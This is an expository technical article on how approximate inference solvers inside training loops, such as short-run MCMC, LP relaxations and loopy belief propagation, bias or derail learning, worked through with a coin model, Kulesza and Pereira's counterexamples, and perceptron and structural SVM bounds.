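# How approximate inference inside the learning loop can mislead training

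## Inference as a step of learning, and why its errors do not average out

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model fits a set of examples. For many models, each adjustment first requires a smaller computation. The training program holds the parameters fixed and computes the model's highest-scoring output, the probability of some event, or a random sample from the model. This computation is called inference, and a solver is any procedure that carries it out. Training therefore runs as two loops, an outer one that changes the parameters and an inner one that does inference before each change.

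Exact inference is often infeasible because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their size, so people use an approximate solver instead. In a finished model, the approximation causes an occasional wrong answer. During training, however, the approximate answer determines how the parameters change, and the next round of inference uses the changed parameters. After thousands of rounds, training may converge to the wrong parameters or not converge at all. Sometimes no parameters would work with the solver in use.

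Much of the theory comes from structured prediction, which predicts outputs with many interdependent parts, such as the parse tree of a sentence or a label for every pixel of an image. The same problem occurs in energy-based models, models with hidden variables, networks that iterate until their state stops changing, and the reinforcement learning of language models.

### Scores, probabilities and what a solver computes

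Part-of-speech tagging is about the simplest structured problem. The input x is a sentence, and the output y is a sequence of tags, one per word: determiner, noun, verb and so on. A scoring model turns each pair (x, y) into a list of feature counts Φ(x, y), for example how often a determiner, a noun and a verb follow one another, or how often the word "saw" carries the tag for a verb. It multiplies each count by a parameter and adds up the results. With θ for the vector of parameters, the score is θ · Φ(x, y). To get probabilities, exponentiate the scores and divide by their total:

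p(y | x) = exp(θ · Φ(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(θ · Φ(x, y′)), with the sum running over every possible output y′.

Z(x) is the partition function. For a twenty-word sentence and a set of 45 tags, it has 45²⁰ terms, about 10³³.

An energy-based model is the same construction with the sign flipped. It gives each point an energy E, and a point's probability is proportional to exp(−E), so low energy means high probability. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) specifies any such model by its energy, inference procedure and learning method, and treats image generators, representation learning and much of reinforcement learning as special cases. When the learning method runs the inference procedure at every step, the two can't be chosen independently.

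MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the output with the highest score. It does not need the partition function Z(x), which, as Dai and Du point out, is the same for every candidate output and so cannot change which one scores highest. Marginals are the model's probabilities for single variables or small groups of variables, such as the probability that the third word is a verb, whatever the other tags are. Sampling draws whole outputs at random, each with the probability the model assigns to it.

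These computations can give quite different results for the same model. Suppose a two-word sentence has only three taggings with non-negligible probability: noun–noun with 0.4, verb–noun with 0.3 and verb–verb with 0.3. MAP inference returns noun–noun, but the marginal probability that the first word is a verb is 0.6. A sampler returns noun–noun in about 40 of 100 draws.

For a sequence of words, where each term of the score involves only two neighbouring tags, all of this takes little computation. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of the 10³³ taggings in roughly 20 × 45² = 40,500 steps, because at each position it keeps only the best route to each tag. This shortcut does not work on a grid of pixels or any other graph with many cycles. MAP inference on general graphs is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently, and computing Z is at least as hard.

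### Where inference enters the update

The standard way to fit θ is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the training outputs are most probable. For one training pair (x, y*), the quantity to maximise is

log p(y* | x) = θ · Φ(x, y*) − log Z(x).

Gradient ascent moves θ a small distance along the derivative of this expression. The first term contributes Φ(x, y*), which the program can read off the training example. The second needs one application of the chain rule, which Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, write out step by step for a general energy:

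∇ log Z(x) = Σ exp(θ · Φ(x, y)) Φ(x, y) / Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) Φ(x, y).

The right-hand side is the average of the features under the model. The gradient is therefore the features of the correct output minus the model's average features. Over a whole training set it is the data average minus the model average. (For an energy that is not a weighted sum of features, −∇E takes the place of Φ and nothing else changes.)

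Learning stops where the two averages agree. Heinemann and Globerson (2012), in *What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations*, call this the moment matching condition and show that a popular approximation to Z can make it impossible to satisfy. With exact inference and a score linear in θ, the log-likelihood is concave, so learning cannot get stuck at a lesser peak, and any parameters that match the averages maximize the likelihood.

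The data average takes almost no computation, since the program counts it only once. The model average changes whenever θ changes, and computing it requires inference. If Φ is a sum of local pieces, the program can compute the average from the marginals of those pieces. Otherwise, it can draw samples and average their features. Either way, it must repeat the work for every sentence and every gradient step. A hundred passes over a training set of 40,000 sentences require four million calls to the solver, which is why fast approximate solvers are so appealing.

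In 2002 Collins, in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, proposed a rule that does without probabilities. The structured perceptron runs MAP inference on a training sentence and gets the model's best output ŷ. If ŷ is correct, nothing happens. If not, the update is

θ ← θ + Φ(x, y*) − Φ(x, ŷ).

Collins gives the example sentence "the man saw the dog", whose correct tags are D N V D N (D for determiner, N for noun, V for verb). Suppose the current parameters rank D N N D N highest, with "saw" as a noun. The update adds 1 to the parameters for the tag triples D-N-V, N-V-D and V-D-N and for "saw" as a verb. It subtracts 1 from those for D-N-N, N-N-D and N-D-N and for "saw" as a noun. The other parameters don't change. The rule has the same form as the likelihood gradient, except that the features of the top-ranked output replace the model average.

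An approximate solver can make this rule fail in two ways. It may return a wrong tagging when the parameters already rank the correct one first, causing an unnecessary update. Or it may return the correct tagging because it missed a wrong one that scores higher, so a needed update doesn't happen. Collins proved a limit on the number of mistakes the perceptron can make when some parameters get every example right by a margin, but the proof assumes that ŷ is the highest-scoring output.

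### A bad prediction and a bad update

The same solver, with the same error rate, does different harm in training than in prediction. Suppose a tagger has good parameters but uses a fast, approximate search to make predictions. On some sentences the search misses the best tagging, and the user sees a wrong one. These errors don't change the parameters, so the user can get the right answer by rerunning the sentence with a slower search.

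During training, the solver's error goes into the parameters θ and stays there after the solver has finished. A slower search at test time does not remove the error. It may even make the results worse, because it can find outputs that the model scores highly but a faster search may have missed.

In *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (2007), Kulesza and Pereira explained why a guarantee that suits prediction may not suit learning. In prediction, the score is given and the solver looks for the output that scores highest, so by that standard an output within ten per cent of the best score is nearly as good as the best. In learning, we cannot yet assume that a high score means a good output, because the purpose of learning is to find scores for which this is true. An output with a near-best score can be wrong in every part, and the update subtracts its features.

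Kulesza and Pereira also acknowledge that researchers had been using approximate solvers as drop-in replacements during training, often with good results. Their point is that a solver's quality, measured by the scores it reaches, is not enough to determine whether training with it will work. *Learning Mixtures of Submodular Shells with Application to Document Summarization* (2012) applies the warning to a setting where the scores are too expressive for exact inference. It repeats that a drop-in approximation "could mislead the learning algorithm" and looks instead for a bound on the quality of the resulting predictions.

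### Noise cancels and bias stays

Plenty of inexact answers are harmless, though. Write the direction that an approximate solver delivers as

g(θ) + b(θ) + ε,

where g(θ) is the exact gradient, ε is random error that averages zero, and b(θ) is whatever error remains after averaging over the solver's randomness. An update with a nonzero b is a biased update.

The term ε can be very large without doing lasting damage. Song and Kingma note that a single exact sample from the model is enough for an unbiased estimate of the likelihood gradient. One sample gives a very poor estimate of an average, but each update moves θ only a little, so over many updates the ε terms largely cancel while the g terms add up. If the step size also shrinks at a suitable rate, θ converges to the answer that exact inference would give. Nearly all modern machine learning depends on this cancellation, because it estimates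 gradients from small random batches of data.

That remedy does not work for the term b, which points the same way at every update near a given θ and so accumulates. Learning now stops where g(θ) + b(θ) = 0, which is generally not where g(θ) = 0. For a small bias and a single parameter, the displacement is about b divided by the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, so a tiny inference error can shift a parameter a long way if the data hardly constrain it. A larger bias may leave g + b with no zero, and then θ never converges.

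Inference with a deterministic solver contributes no ε. Greedy search, for example, always gives the same answer for the same sentence and parameters, so its whole error is b. The errors on different training sentences may point in different directions and partly cancel, but nothing guarantees that they do.

### A coin and a sampler that stops too soon

A model with one parameter can illustrate this numerically. A coin lands heads (x = 1) or tails (x = 0), and the model gives x a probability proportional to exp(θx). The partition function is 1 + exp(θ), and the probability of heads is σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). In the data, 70 per cent of tosses are heads. The likelihood gradient is the data average minus the model average, 0.7 − σ(θ). It is zero when σ(θ) = 0.7, or θ = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

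Nobody needs a sampler for a coin, but suppose the training program uses one anyway, of the kind that large models require. Markov chain sampling (MCMC) starts from some state and makes many small random moves, and the state follows the model's distribution only in the long run. The coin's chain starts at tails. At each step, with probability ½, it replaces its state with a fresh draw from the model, and otherwise it stays put. After k steps there is a chance of 2⁻ᵏ that no replacement has ever happened, in which case the state is still tails. If at least one has happened, the state is an exact sample. The average state after k steps is therefore (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)σ(θ), a little below the true model average, and the average update is proportional to

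0.7 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)σ(θ).

Setting this to zero gives the place where learning stops.

| Steps k | Sampler's average | Model's probability of heads when learning stops | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 σ(θ) | no such point | grows without bound |
| 2 | 0.75 σ(θ) | 0.933 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 0.875 σ(θ) | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.999 σ(θ) | 0.701 | 0.851 |
| exact | σ(θ) | 0.7 | 0.847 |

With one sampling step, the sampler's average cannot exceed 0.5, however large θ becomes. The data average is 0.7, so the update is always positive and never smaller than 0.2 times the step size. θ therefore keeps growing, and the model approaches a coin that always lands heads. Whether this happens depends on the data as well as the sampler. If the data had contained 40 per cent heads, learning with one sampling step would have stopped, but at σ = 0.8, twice the right value.

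Running more chains does not reduce the bias. At the correct θ the three-step sampler's average is 0.6125 where it should be 0.7, a bias of 0.0875. A single chain's state has a standard deviation of about 0.49 around that average. Averaging 100 chains reduces the random error to 0.049, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.0049, but the bias stays at 0.0875. Beyond roughly thirty chains, most of the remaining error is bias. With an exact sampler, by contrast, smaller steps reduce the error even when each update uses only one draw. At a fixed step size of 0.01, θ varies around 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and at a step size of 0.0001 the standard deviation falls to 0.007.

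In the two-step case, suppose training starts at θ = 0, a fair coin, where the average log-likelihood per toss is −0.693. The updates push θ upwards, and the fit improves until θ reaches 0.85, where the log-likelihood is −0.611, the best possible. But the update there is still 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.175 times the step size, more than half of what it was at the start. So θ passes the best value and settles at 2.64, where the log-likelihood is −0.861, which is worse than before training.

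None of this is visible during training. When learning stops, the two-step sampler produces heads 0.75 × 0.933 = 70 per cent of the time, as in the data, and the measured gradient is zero. The model is still wrong, because θ has moved just far enough to compensate for the sampler's bias towards tails. If an exact sampler replaces the two-step one after training, heads come up 93 per cent of the time.

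Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, proved that short chains behave this way in general. Their result covers reversible chains that can get from any state to any other, which include the usual samplers. After k steps, the chain's average of any quantity equals the model's average plus a correction that depends on k, the starting distribution and the parameters. In the coin example, the correction is −2⁻ᵏσ(θ). The correction fades once k exceeds the chain's mixing time, roughly the number of steps the chain takes to forget its start. If training with such a chain converges, running the chain for k steps from the same starting distribution reproduces the data's averages, but the model's long-run distribution generally does not.

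Whether that is a failure depends on what the training was for. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) uses the effect deliberately. It starts short chains from random noise, keeps the trained chain as an image generator, and discards the learned energy. The two-step coin sampler is also fine for someone who needs only samples, but not for someone who needs the probabilities. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) found the image counterpart of the 93 per cent coin. Networks trained with chains that had not converged produced realistic pictures after short runs, but long runs from the same networks drifted far from anything in the training data, so their energies did not define even approximate densities of that data.

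The starting state matters as much as the number of steps. Start each chain at a randomly chosen training toss instead of at tails, and the average after k steps becomes 0.7 × 2⁻ᵏ + (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)σ(θ). The average update is then proportional to

(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)(0.7 − σ(θ)),

which is the exact gradient multiplied by a constant. Learning is slower, at half speed for k = 1, but it stops at σ(θ) = 0.7 for every k, including the one-step case that diverged before. Starting at the data is the idea behind contrastive divergence, a widely used way of training energy-based models.

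In the coin example, training stops at the right parameters because the model can match its data exactly. At σ(θ) = 0.7 the chain starts in its own long-run distribution, and further steps leave it there. But a model too simple for its data has no parameters that match the data exactly, so even at the best θ the chain moves away from the data from its first step. After a few steps its average usually matches neither the data nor the model, and the bias returns.

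## Two counterexamples in which a good solver defeats learning

The sampler in the coin example was poor, and running it for ten steps instead of two would have nearly fixed it. Kulesza and Pereira built two small examples in which a solver that is good at prediction still ruins learning. In the first, a triangle graph, the solver has a respectable proven guarantee on its answers, but no parameters make its predictions correct. In the second, a graph of four nodes, good parameters exist, but the perceptron moves away from them forever.

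### Separable, and separable with a given solver

A training set is separable if some parameters θ give the correct output the highest score on every example. Collins's limit on the number of perceptron mistakes assumes separability. An approximate solver may not return the highest-scoring output, so Kulesza and Pereira call a training set algorithmically separable, for a given solver, if some θ makes that solver return the correct output on every example.

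Let h(x; θ) be the highest-scoring output, A(x; θ) the solver's output, and L a loss that is zero when the output is correct and positive otherwise. The data are separable if some θ makes the average of L(h(x; θ), x) zero, and algorithmically separable if some θ makes the average of L(A(x; θ), x) zero. The two conditions are the same when the solver is exact, but neither implies the other for an arbitrary solver.

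Learning then needs two things: a θ at which the solver predicts well, and a training rule that can find it.

### A triangle that no parameters can solve

In the triangle, node 1 takes label A or B, node 2 takes B or C, and node 3 takes C or A, so every pair of nodes has exactly one label in common. An edge contributes a score when both its nodes take their common label: s₁₂ if nodes 1 and 2 are both B, s₂₃ if nodes 2 and 3 are both C, and s₃₁ if nodes 3 and 1 are both A. Only one edge can contribute at a time, because any two edges share a node that would need a different label for each. The best labelling therefore matches the two nodes of the edge with the largest s and gives the remaining node either of its labels.

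On three nodes anyone can find this by inspection. On a large graph the same kind of problem is NP-hard, and a common approach is an LP relaxation. The solver writes the problem as a program with a 0-or-1 variable for each label at each node and for each possible match. It then allows every variable to take fractional values, which leaves a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. A node may now be half A and half B. Each node has one unit to divide between its two labels, and no match can exceed the share of the label it uses. Writing m₁₂, m₂₃ and m₃₁ for the three matches, the solver maximises

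s₁₂m₁₂ + s₂₃m₂₃ + s₃₁m₃₁, where any two of the m's add up to at most 1.

The correct solution sets the match with the largest s to 1 and the others to 0. Another candidate sets all three to ½ and scores (s₁₂ + s₂₃ + s₃₁)/2. This is higher than the correct solution's score whenever the two smaller s values add up to more than the largest. Setting everything to ½ is the least informative answer possible, since it splits every node evenly between its labels.

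The relaxation does well by the usual standard for prediction. Half the sum of the three s values is at most 3/2 times the largest, so the relaxed score is never more than 3/2 times the best true score.

Now suppose the edge scores have to be learned. The input is three positive numbers, x = (x₁₂, x₂₃, x₃₁), and the model has three positive parameters, with s₁₂ = θ₁₂x₁₂ and so on. The inputs (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4) are equally likely, and a labelling is correct if it matches the ends of the edge with the largest input. With exact inference this is easy, because θ = (1, 1, 1) and any θ close to it solve the problem.

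With the relaxation it is impossible. To get (4, 3, 3) right, the correct labelling must at least outscore the other valid ones, so 4θ₁₂ must exceed both 3θ₂₃ and 3θ₃₁. The other two inputs impose the same condition on the other edges. In particular, (3, 4, 3) requires 4θ₂₃ > 3θ₁₂, and (3, 3, 4) requires 4θ₃₁ > 3θ₁₂. So θ₂₃ and θ₃₁ are each more than ¾θ₁₂. Put this into the score of the all-halves solution on the input (4, 3, 3):

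½(4θ₁₂ + 3θ₂₃ + 3θ₃₁) > ½(4θ₁₂ + 9⁄4 θ₁₂ + 9⁄4 θ₁₂) = 4.25 θ₁₂ > 4θ₁₂.

The last quantity, 4θ₁₂, is the score of the correct labelling. By symmetry, the same happens on the other two inputs. Any θ that ranks the valid labellings correctly therefore makes the all-halves solution outscore the correct labelling on all three inputs. A θ that ranks them wrongly also fails, so the data, though separable, are not algorithmically separable.

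Rounding the fractional answer to a valid one does not help at such a θ, because the solver returns the same all-halves solution for all three inputs, while the correct answers differ. No choice of parameters gets more than two of the three inputs right. Setting θ = (1, 1, 0.1), for instance, gets two right by giving the third edge little weight.

A perceptron trained with this solver would move away from good parameters even if it started there. Suppose it starts at θ = (10, 10, 10). On (4, 3, 3), the correct labelling has features (4, 0, 0) and the all-halves solution has (2, 1.5, 1.5), so the update adds (2, −1.5, −1.5). The other two inputs produce the same update with the entries rotated, so the first pass ends at (9, 9, 9). Each of the next five passes subtracts another 1 from each parameter, reaching (4, 4, 4), even though the parameters ranked the valid labellings correctly from the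 start. After that, the pattern becomes irregular because the solver sometimes returns a valid labelling.

### Four nodes and loopy belief propagation

The second example has usable parameters. Its graph has two nodes of type A and two of type B. Each A node is a neighbour of both B nodes, and the B nodes are neighbours of each other. Every node is labelled +1 or −1. Each A node labelled +1 adds α to the score, and each B node labelled +1 adds β. Each pair of neighbours with the same label adds a reward large enough that the best labelling is always all +1 or all −1. All +1 scores 2α + 2β more than all −1, so exact inference predicts sign(α + β) for every node.

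Loopy belief propagation computes its answer by passing messages. Each node repeatedly sends each neighbour a number that adds up the evidence for +1 from the node's own score and from its other neighbours. On a tree this is exact, because each piece of evidence reaches each node by a single route. On a graph with cycles the evidence comes back round and enters the sum again. Let a be the message from an A node to a B node, b the message from a B node to an A node, and c the message between the two B nodes. When the reward for agreement is large, one round of message passing is

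a ← α + b,  b ← β + a + c,  c ← β + 2a.

Starting from zero, five rounds give a = 5α + 6β, b = 8α + 9β and c = 8α + 7β. The coefficients keep growing by about 52 per cent a round, but in all three messages the ratio of β's coefficient to α's settles at about 1.089. The growth factor ρ solves ρ³ = ρ + 2, and the ratio is (1 + ρ)/ρ². The B nodes have three neighbours and the A nodes only two, so evidence from the B nodes circulates slightly more often. The prediction is sign(α + 1.089β).

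As a predictor, this almost always matches exact inference. The two differ only when α and β have opposite signs and |α| is between 1 and 1.089 times |β|, which happens about 1.4 per cent of the time for a pair (α, β) pointing in a random direction. For example, if α = 1 and β = −0.95, then α + β = 0.05, so exact inference predicts +1. Belief propagation gives 1 − 1.035 = −0.035, so it predicts −1.

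The training set has two examples and the model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. In example (a), α = θ₁ and β = 0.95θ₂, and the correct answer is −1 everywhere. In example (b), α = θ₂ and β = 0.95θ₁, and the correct answer is +1. Belief propagation gets both examples right at (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, −1). These parameters give α = 1 and β = −0.95 on (a), which is the case just computed, and the signs are reversed on (b). Exact inference gets both examples wrong at (1, −1), but that doesn't matter to someone who will predict with belief propagation. Exact inference gets both right at other parameters, such as (−1, 1).

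For this problem, the perceptron subtracts (1, 0.95) from θ after a mistake on (a) and adds (0.95, 1) after a mistake on (b). The table shows its updates starting from the origin, with ties counted as +1.

| θ before | Example | Correct answer | Exact inference | Belief propagation | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a | −1 | +1 | +1 | (−1, −0.95) |
| (−1, −0.95) | b | +1 | −1 | −1 | (−0.05, 0.05) |
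| (−0.05, 0.05) | a | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1.05, −0.90) |
| (−1.05, −0.90) | b | +1 | −1 | −1 | (−0.10, 0.10) |
| (−0.10, 0.10) | a | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1.10, −0.85) |

With exact inference, training would have finished after the second row, since θ = (−0.05, 0.05) gets both examples right, but with belief propagation the same θ gets both wrong. Each pass makes two mistakes and changes θ by (−0.05, +0.05) in total, so after n passes θ is (−0.05n, 0.05n), which points in the opposite direction from (1, −1). The mistakes never stop, and θ grows without limit.

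### Why the feedback is upside down

The two solvers impose these conditions on θ:

- exact inference: θ₁ + 0.95θ₂ < 0 and 0.95θ₁ + θ₂ > 0;
- belief propagation: θ₁ + 1.035θ₂ < 0 and 1.035θ₁ + θ₂ > 0.

The figure 1.035 is 0.95 × 1.089. This small change raises the coefficient from below 1 to above 1. The parameters that satisfy the exact conditions form a wedge about three degrees wide around the direction (−1, 1). Those that satisfy the belief-propagation conditions form a wedge about two degrees wide around (1, −1), on the other side of the origin.

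Even with belief propagation, each perceptron update does what it should when taken alone. On example (a), belief propagation reports the sign of θ₁ + 1.035θ₂, which ought to be negative. The update after a mistake on (a) lowers this quantity by 1.9831, but the update after a mistake on (b) raises it by 1.9849, so a full pass moves it 0.0017 in the wrong direction. With exact inference, the relevant quantity is θ₁ + 0.95θ₂. The two updates change it by −1.9025 and +1.9000, so a full pass moves it 0.0025 in the right direction. Because the two updates nearly cancel, the solver's small error is enough to reverse the net change.

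This training set is learnable with belief propagation. Kulesza and Pereira note that a grid search over θ would be slow but would succeed. Only the direction of θ matters here, so trying 360 directions one degree apart would be enough. A different update would also work. On this graph, belief propagation exactly maximises a slightly different score, in which β is multiplied by 1.089. A perceptron whose updates use that score's features, (1, 1.035) and (1.035, 1), gets both examples right after one pass. For a general graph, however, nobody knows such a formula in advance.

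### The mistake bound and the line that needs a maximiser

Collins's theorem for the structured perceptron shows what goes wrong. Suppose a unit vector U separates the training set with margin γ, meaning that on every example U · Φ(x, y*) exceeds U · Φ(x, y) by at least γ for every wrong output y. Suppose also that Φ(x, y*) − Φ(x, y) always has length at most R. Then the perceptron, starting from θ = 0, makes at most R²/γ² mistakes, regardless of the number of possible outputs or passes through the data.

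The proof measures the length of θ in two ways. Let θₖ be the parameters just before mistake number k, let ŷ be the wrong output that the solver returned, and let d = Φ(x, y*) − Φ(x, ŷ), so that θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + d. By the margin assumption U · d ≥ γ, so each mistake increases U · θ by at least γ. After k mistakes U · θₖ₊₁ ≥ kγ, and since U has length 1,

‖θₖ₊₁‖ ≥ kγ.

This half of the proof works for any solver that returns valid outputs, however bad they are. For the other half, expand the square:

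‖θₖ₊₁‖² = ‖θₖ‖² + 2θₖ · d + ‖d‖² ≤ ‖θₖ‖² + R².

This step requires a true maximiser because the inequality drops the middle term, which is valid only if θₖ · d ≤ 0, meaning that ŷ scores at least as high as the correct output under the current parameters. An exact solver ensures this by definition, so ‖θₖ₊₁‖² ≤ kR². Combining the two bounds gives k²γ² ≤ kR², so k ≤ R²/γ².

In the four-node example, R² = 1.9025 and γ² = 0.00125, so the bound R²/γ² allows at most 1,522 mistakes. Training with exact inference makes two, while training with belief propagation exceeds the bound on pass 762. The bound fails because its proof requires the middle term, 2θ · d, to be zero or negative, and here it is positive. At θ = (−0.05, 0.05), the correct answer to example (a) already has the higher score, but belief propagation returns the wrong one, and θ · d is +0.0025. On the next pass it is +0.0050, and it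 keeps growing. Beam search and greedy search can violate the same requirement by missing outputs that score higher than the one they return.

The inequality θₖ · d ≤ 0 still holds under an LP relaxation. A linear program always has an optimum at a corner of the region it searches, and the relaxation keeps every valid labelling as a corner while adding some fractional ones. The solver is therefore an exact maximiser over a larger set of outputs. That set includes the correct labelling, so whatever the solver returns scores at least as high. Kulesza and Pereira conclude that the bound R²/γ² still holds if U scores the correct labelling above every wrong labelling and every fractional corner by the margin γ, a condition called algorithmic separability with a margin. In the triangle, no such U exists, so the theorem gives no bound.

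For LP relaxations, algorithmic separability implies separability, because parameters under which the correct labelling beats every corner of the enlarged set also make it beat every valid labelling. The triangle shows that the converse is false. However, Martins, Smith and Xing (2009) proved in *Polyhedral Outer Approximations with Application to Natural Language Parsing* that data separable with a large margin are also algorithmically separable if the parameters are small and every fractional point lies close enough to two valid labellings. The perceptron then makes only finitely many mistakes.

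Their condition is demanding. A large margin requires parameters of at least a certain size, and the inequalities then imply that each fractional point must differ from the two valid labellings by a total of less than 1 across all the 0-or-1 variables. The all-halves point of the triangle differs from every valid labelling by 4.5.

For data that no parameters fit perfectly, Kulesza and Pereira adapted a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error on new inputs when the parameters are drawn at random from around the learned ones. They count a training example as badly wrong if any badly wrong output, valid or fractional, scores too close to the solver's answer. The required gap in score is larger for outputs that differ more from that answer. With high probability, the expected loss of the relaxed predictions is at most this pessimistic training error plus a term that shrinks as the number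 of examples grows. The bound also holds for the triangle, but it doesn't help there because the training error can't reach zero. London, Huang and Getoor (2016), in *Stability and Generalization in Structured Prediction*, later proved PAC-Bayes bounds that also shrink as each example gets larger, for models that learn from a few large examples.

### How often this happens

The counterexamples prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they are. Kulesza and Pereira chose the numbers by hand and note that both counterexamples have strong interactions between neighbours. Still, each failure occurs over a range of inputs. The triangle stays unlearnable until the large input is more than twice the small ones, so (7, 3, 3) and its rotations would be learnable. The four-node example is more sensitive to its numbers. The perceptron still diverges if 0.95 is replaced by any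 value between about 0.918 and 1, but with 0.9 it gets both training examples right after one pass.

LP relaxations work much better on real data than the triangle suggests. In parsing experiments by Martins and colleagues, a parser trained with the relaxation got whole-number solutions, which are exact, on 92.88 per cent of test sentences, compared with 83.47 per cent for a parser trained with exact inference.

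Meshi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2015) offer an explanation in *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction*. Training with the relaxation reduces the amount by which the best relaxed score exceeds the correct labelling's score. This amount is the sum of two gaps, the first between the best relaxed score and the best valid score, and the second between the best valid score and the correct labelling's score. Neither gap can be negative, so as the total approaches zero, the relaxation approaches exactness. Exact training directly reduces only the second gap and may leave the first one large. They also proved that, given enough training data, the share of whole-number solutions on new inputs will be close to the share in training.

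This encouraging result concerns the solver's exactness, not the quality of the learned parameters. When Meshi and colleagues trained on random labels, the solutions were whole numbers just as often, but accuracy fell sharply. They also constructed their own triangle example, which rewards neighbours that disagree. Relaxed training on this example settles on a parameter that gives the correct labelling a top score on both training examples but leaves the relaxation fractional on one of them. They think such a case is unlikely in practice. They add that real data are seldom algorithmically separable, because the models are far from perfect, so the perceptron bound rarely applies as it stands.

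There is no comparable theory for loopy belief propagation, though relaxations did better than both belief propagation and greedy search in the experiments in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*. Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Large Neighborhood Search*, observe that most methods for training a neural network through a combinatorial solver still require an exact solution to the whole problem. For hard scheduling and assignment problems, practitioners instead use heuristics that repeatedly hold most of a solution fixed and re-optimise the rest. Such a heuristic can stop at an output that scores lower than the correct one, in which case the perceptron's guarantee no longer holds.

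## Solvers that miss outputs and solvers that add impossible ones

Greedy search and loopy belief propagation return valid labellings but may miss the best one. An LP relaxation covers every valid labelling but also includes fractional ones, which are not usable answers. In *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable* (2008), Finley and Joachims called the first two methods undergenerating solvers and the relaxation an overgenerating solver. They studied the difference in the structural SVM (support vector machine), a learning method in which the solver also determines when training stops.

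### Training by searching for violated constraints

The perceptron leaves θ alone once the correct output scores highest. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, required more. The correct output must win by a margin, and the margin must be larger against outputs that are more wrong. Let Δ(y) be the loss of output y, for example the percentage of labels it gets wrong. For every training example and every wrong output y, the parameters have to satisfy

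θ · Φ(x, y*) ≥ θ · Φ(x, y) + Δ(y) − ξ.

Each example has a nonnegative slack ξ that measures how far the example falls short. Training minimises ½‖θ‖² plus C times the average slack, where the constant C sets how heavily slack is penalised.

The average slack is also an upper bound on the average training loss. If the finished model, with exact inference, predicts a wrong output ŷ on a training example, then ŷ scores at least as high as y*, so the constraint for ŷ can hold only if ξ ≥ Δ(ŷ).

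There are far too many constraints to write out. A dataset with 14 yes-or-no labels and 1,500 examples has 24.6 million of them, and each extra label doubles the number. The cutting-plane algorithm instead builds a short list, starting with no constraints. For each training example, the solver looks for the most violated constraint, which belongs to the output with the largest θ · Φ(x, y) + Δ(y). If its violation exceeds the example's current slack by more than a small tolerance ε, the algorithm adds the constraint to the list and recomputes θ and the slacks. Training stops when a full pass over the examples adds nothing.

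This search is ordinary MAP inference with altered scores. With 14 labels, each wrong label contributes 100/14 ≈ 7.1 to the loss, so the program adds 7.1 to the score of every wrong label value and runs its usual solver.

The algorithm has to stop because each new constraint raises the minimum of the objective by at least a fixed amount, and the minimum can't exceed the objective's value at θ = 0. Tsochantaridis and colleagues proved that the list of constraints never grows beyond the larger of 2nΔ̄/ε and 8CΔ̄R²/ε², where n is the number of examples, Δ̄ the largest loss and R the largest length of a feature difference. The number of possible outputs does not appear in this bound.

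### How training stops too early

When an exact solver finds no violated constraint, there is none. When an undergenerating solver finds none, it may simply have missed it.

Suppose a single training example has a correct output with features (0, 0) and two wrong outputs, y₁ with features (1, 0) and y₂ with features (−1, 1). A relaxation adds an impossible output z with features (0, ⅓). y₁, y₂ and z each have loss 1, and C is large enough that training allows no avoidable slack. The correct output always scores 0, so the others should score −1 or less.

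| Outputs the solver can return | Final θ | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ only (undergenerating) | (−1, 0) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| y₁ and y₂ (exact) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 | −⅔ |
| y₁, y₂ and z (overgenerating) | (−1, −3) | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The undergenerating solver finds y₁, training moves θ to (−1, 0), and the next search finds no violation. Training stops with a reported slack of zero. But y₂ now outscores the correct output by 1, so the true slack is 2, and an exact solver will predict y₂.

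With the overgenerating solver, θ satisfies every real constraint. The extra constraint from z only makes θ longer than it needs to be (‖θ‖² is 10 instead of 5). In harder problems, extra constraints can conflict with the real ones, and in the triangle example of the previous section they rule out every good θ.

### What each kind of solver still guarantees

Finley and Joachims checked which properties of exact cutting-plane training survive.

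| Property of training | Undergenerating solver | Overgenerating solver |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after a bounded number of constraints | yes | yes |
| Final θ and slacks satisfy every real constraint to within ε | no | yes |
| Average slack limits the training loss | no | yes, if the same solver makes the predictions |

The bound on training loss also holds, up to ε, for exact prediction after training with an overgenerating solver, because all the real constraints are still satisfied. It does not hold for greedy prediction, since greedy search can return an output that scores below the correct one.

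An undergenerating solver recovers part of this guarantee if it provably always reaches at least a fraction ρ of the best score. Finley and Joachims showed that the loss on a training example is then at most the slack plus (1 − ρ) θ · Φ(x, y*), as long as the slack satisfies the true constraints. This bound can be very weak. If the correct output scores 500 and ρ is 0.9, the extra term is 50 percentage points. Greedy search and belief propagation have no such ρ on general graphs.

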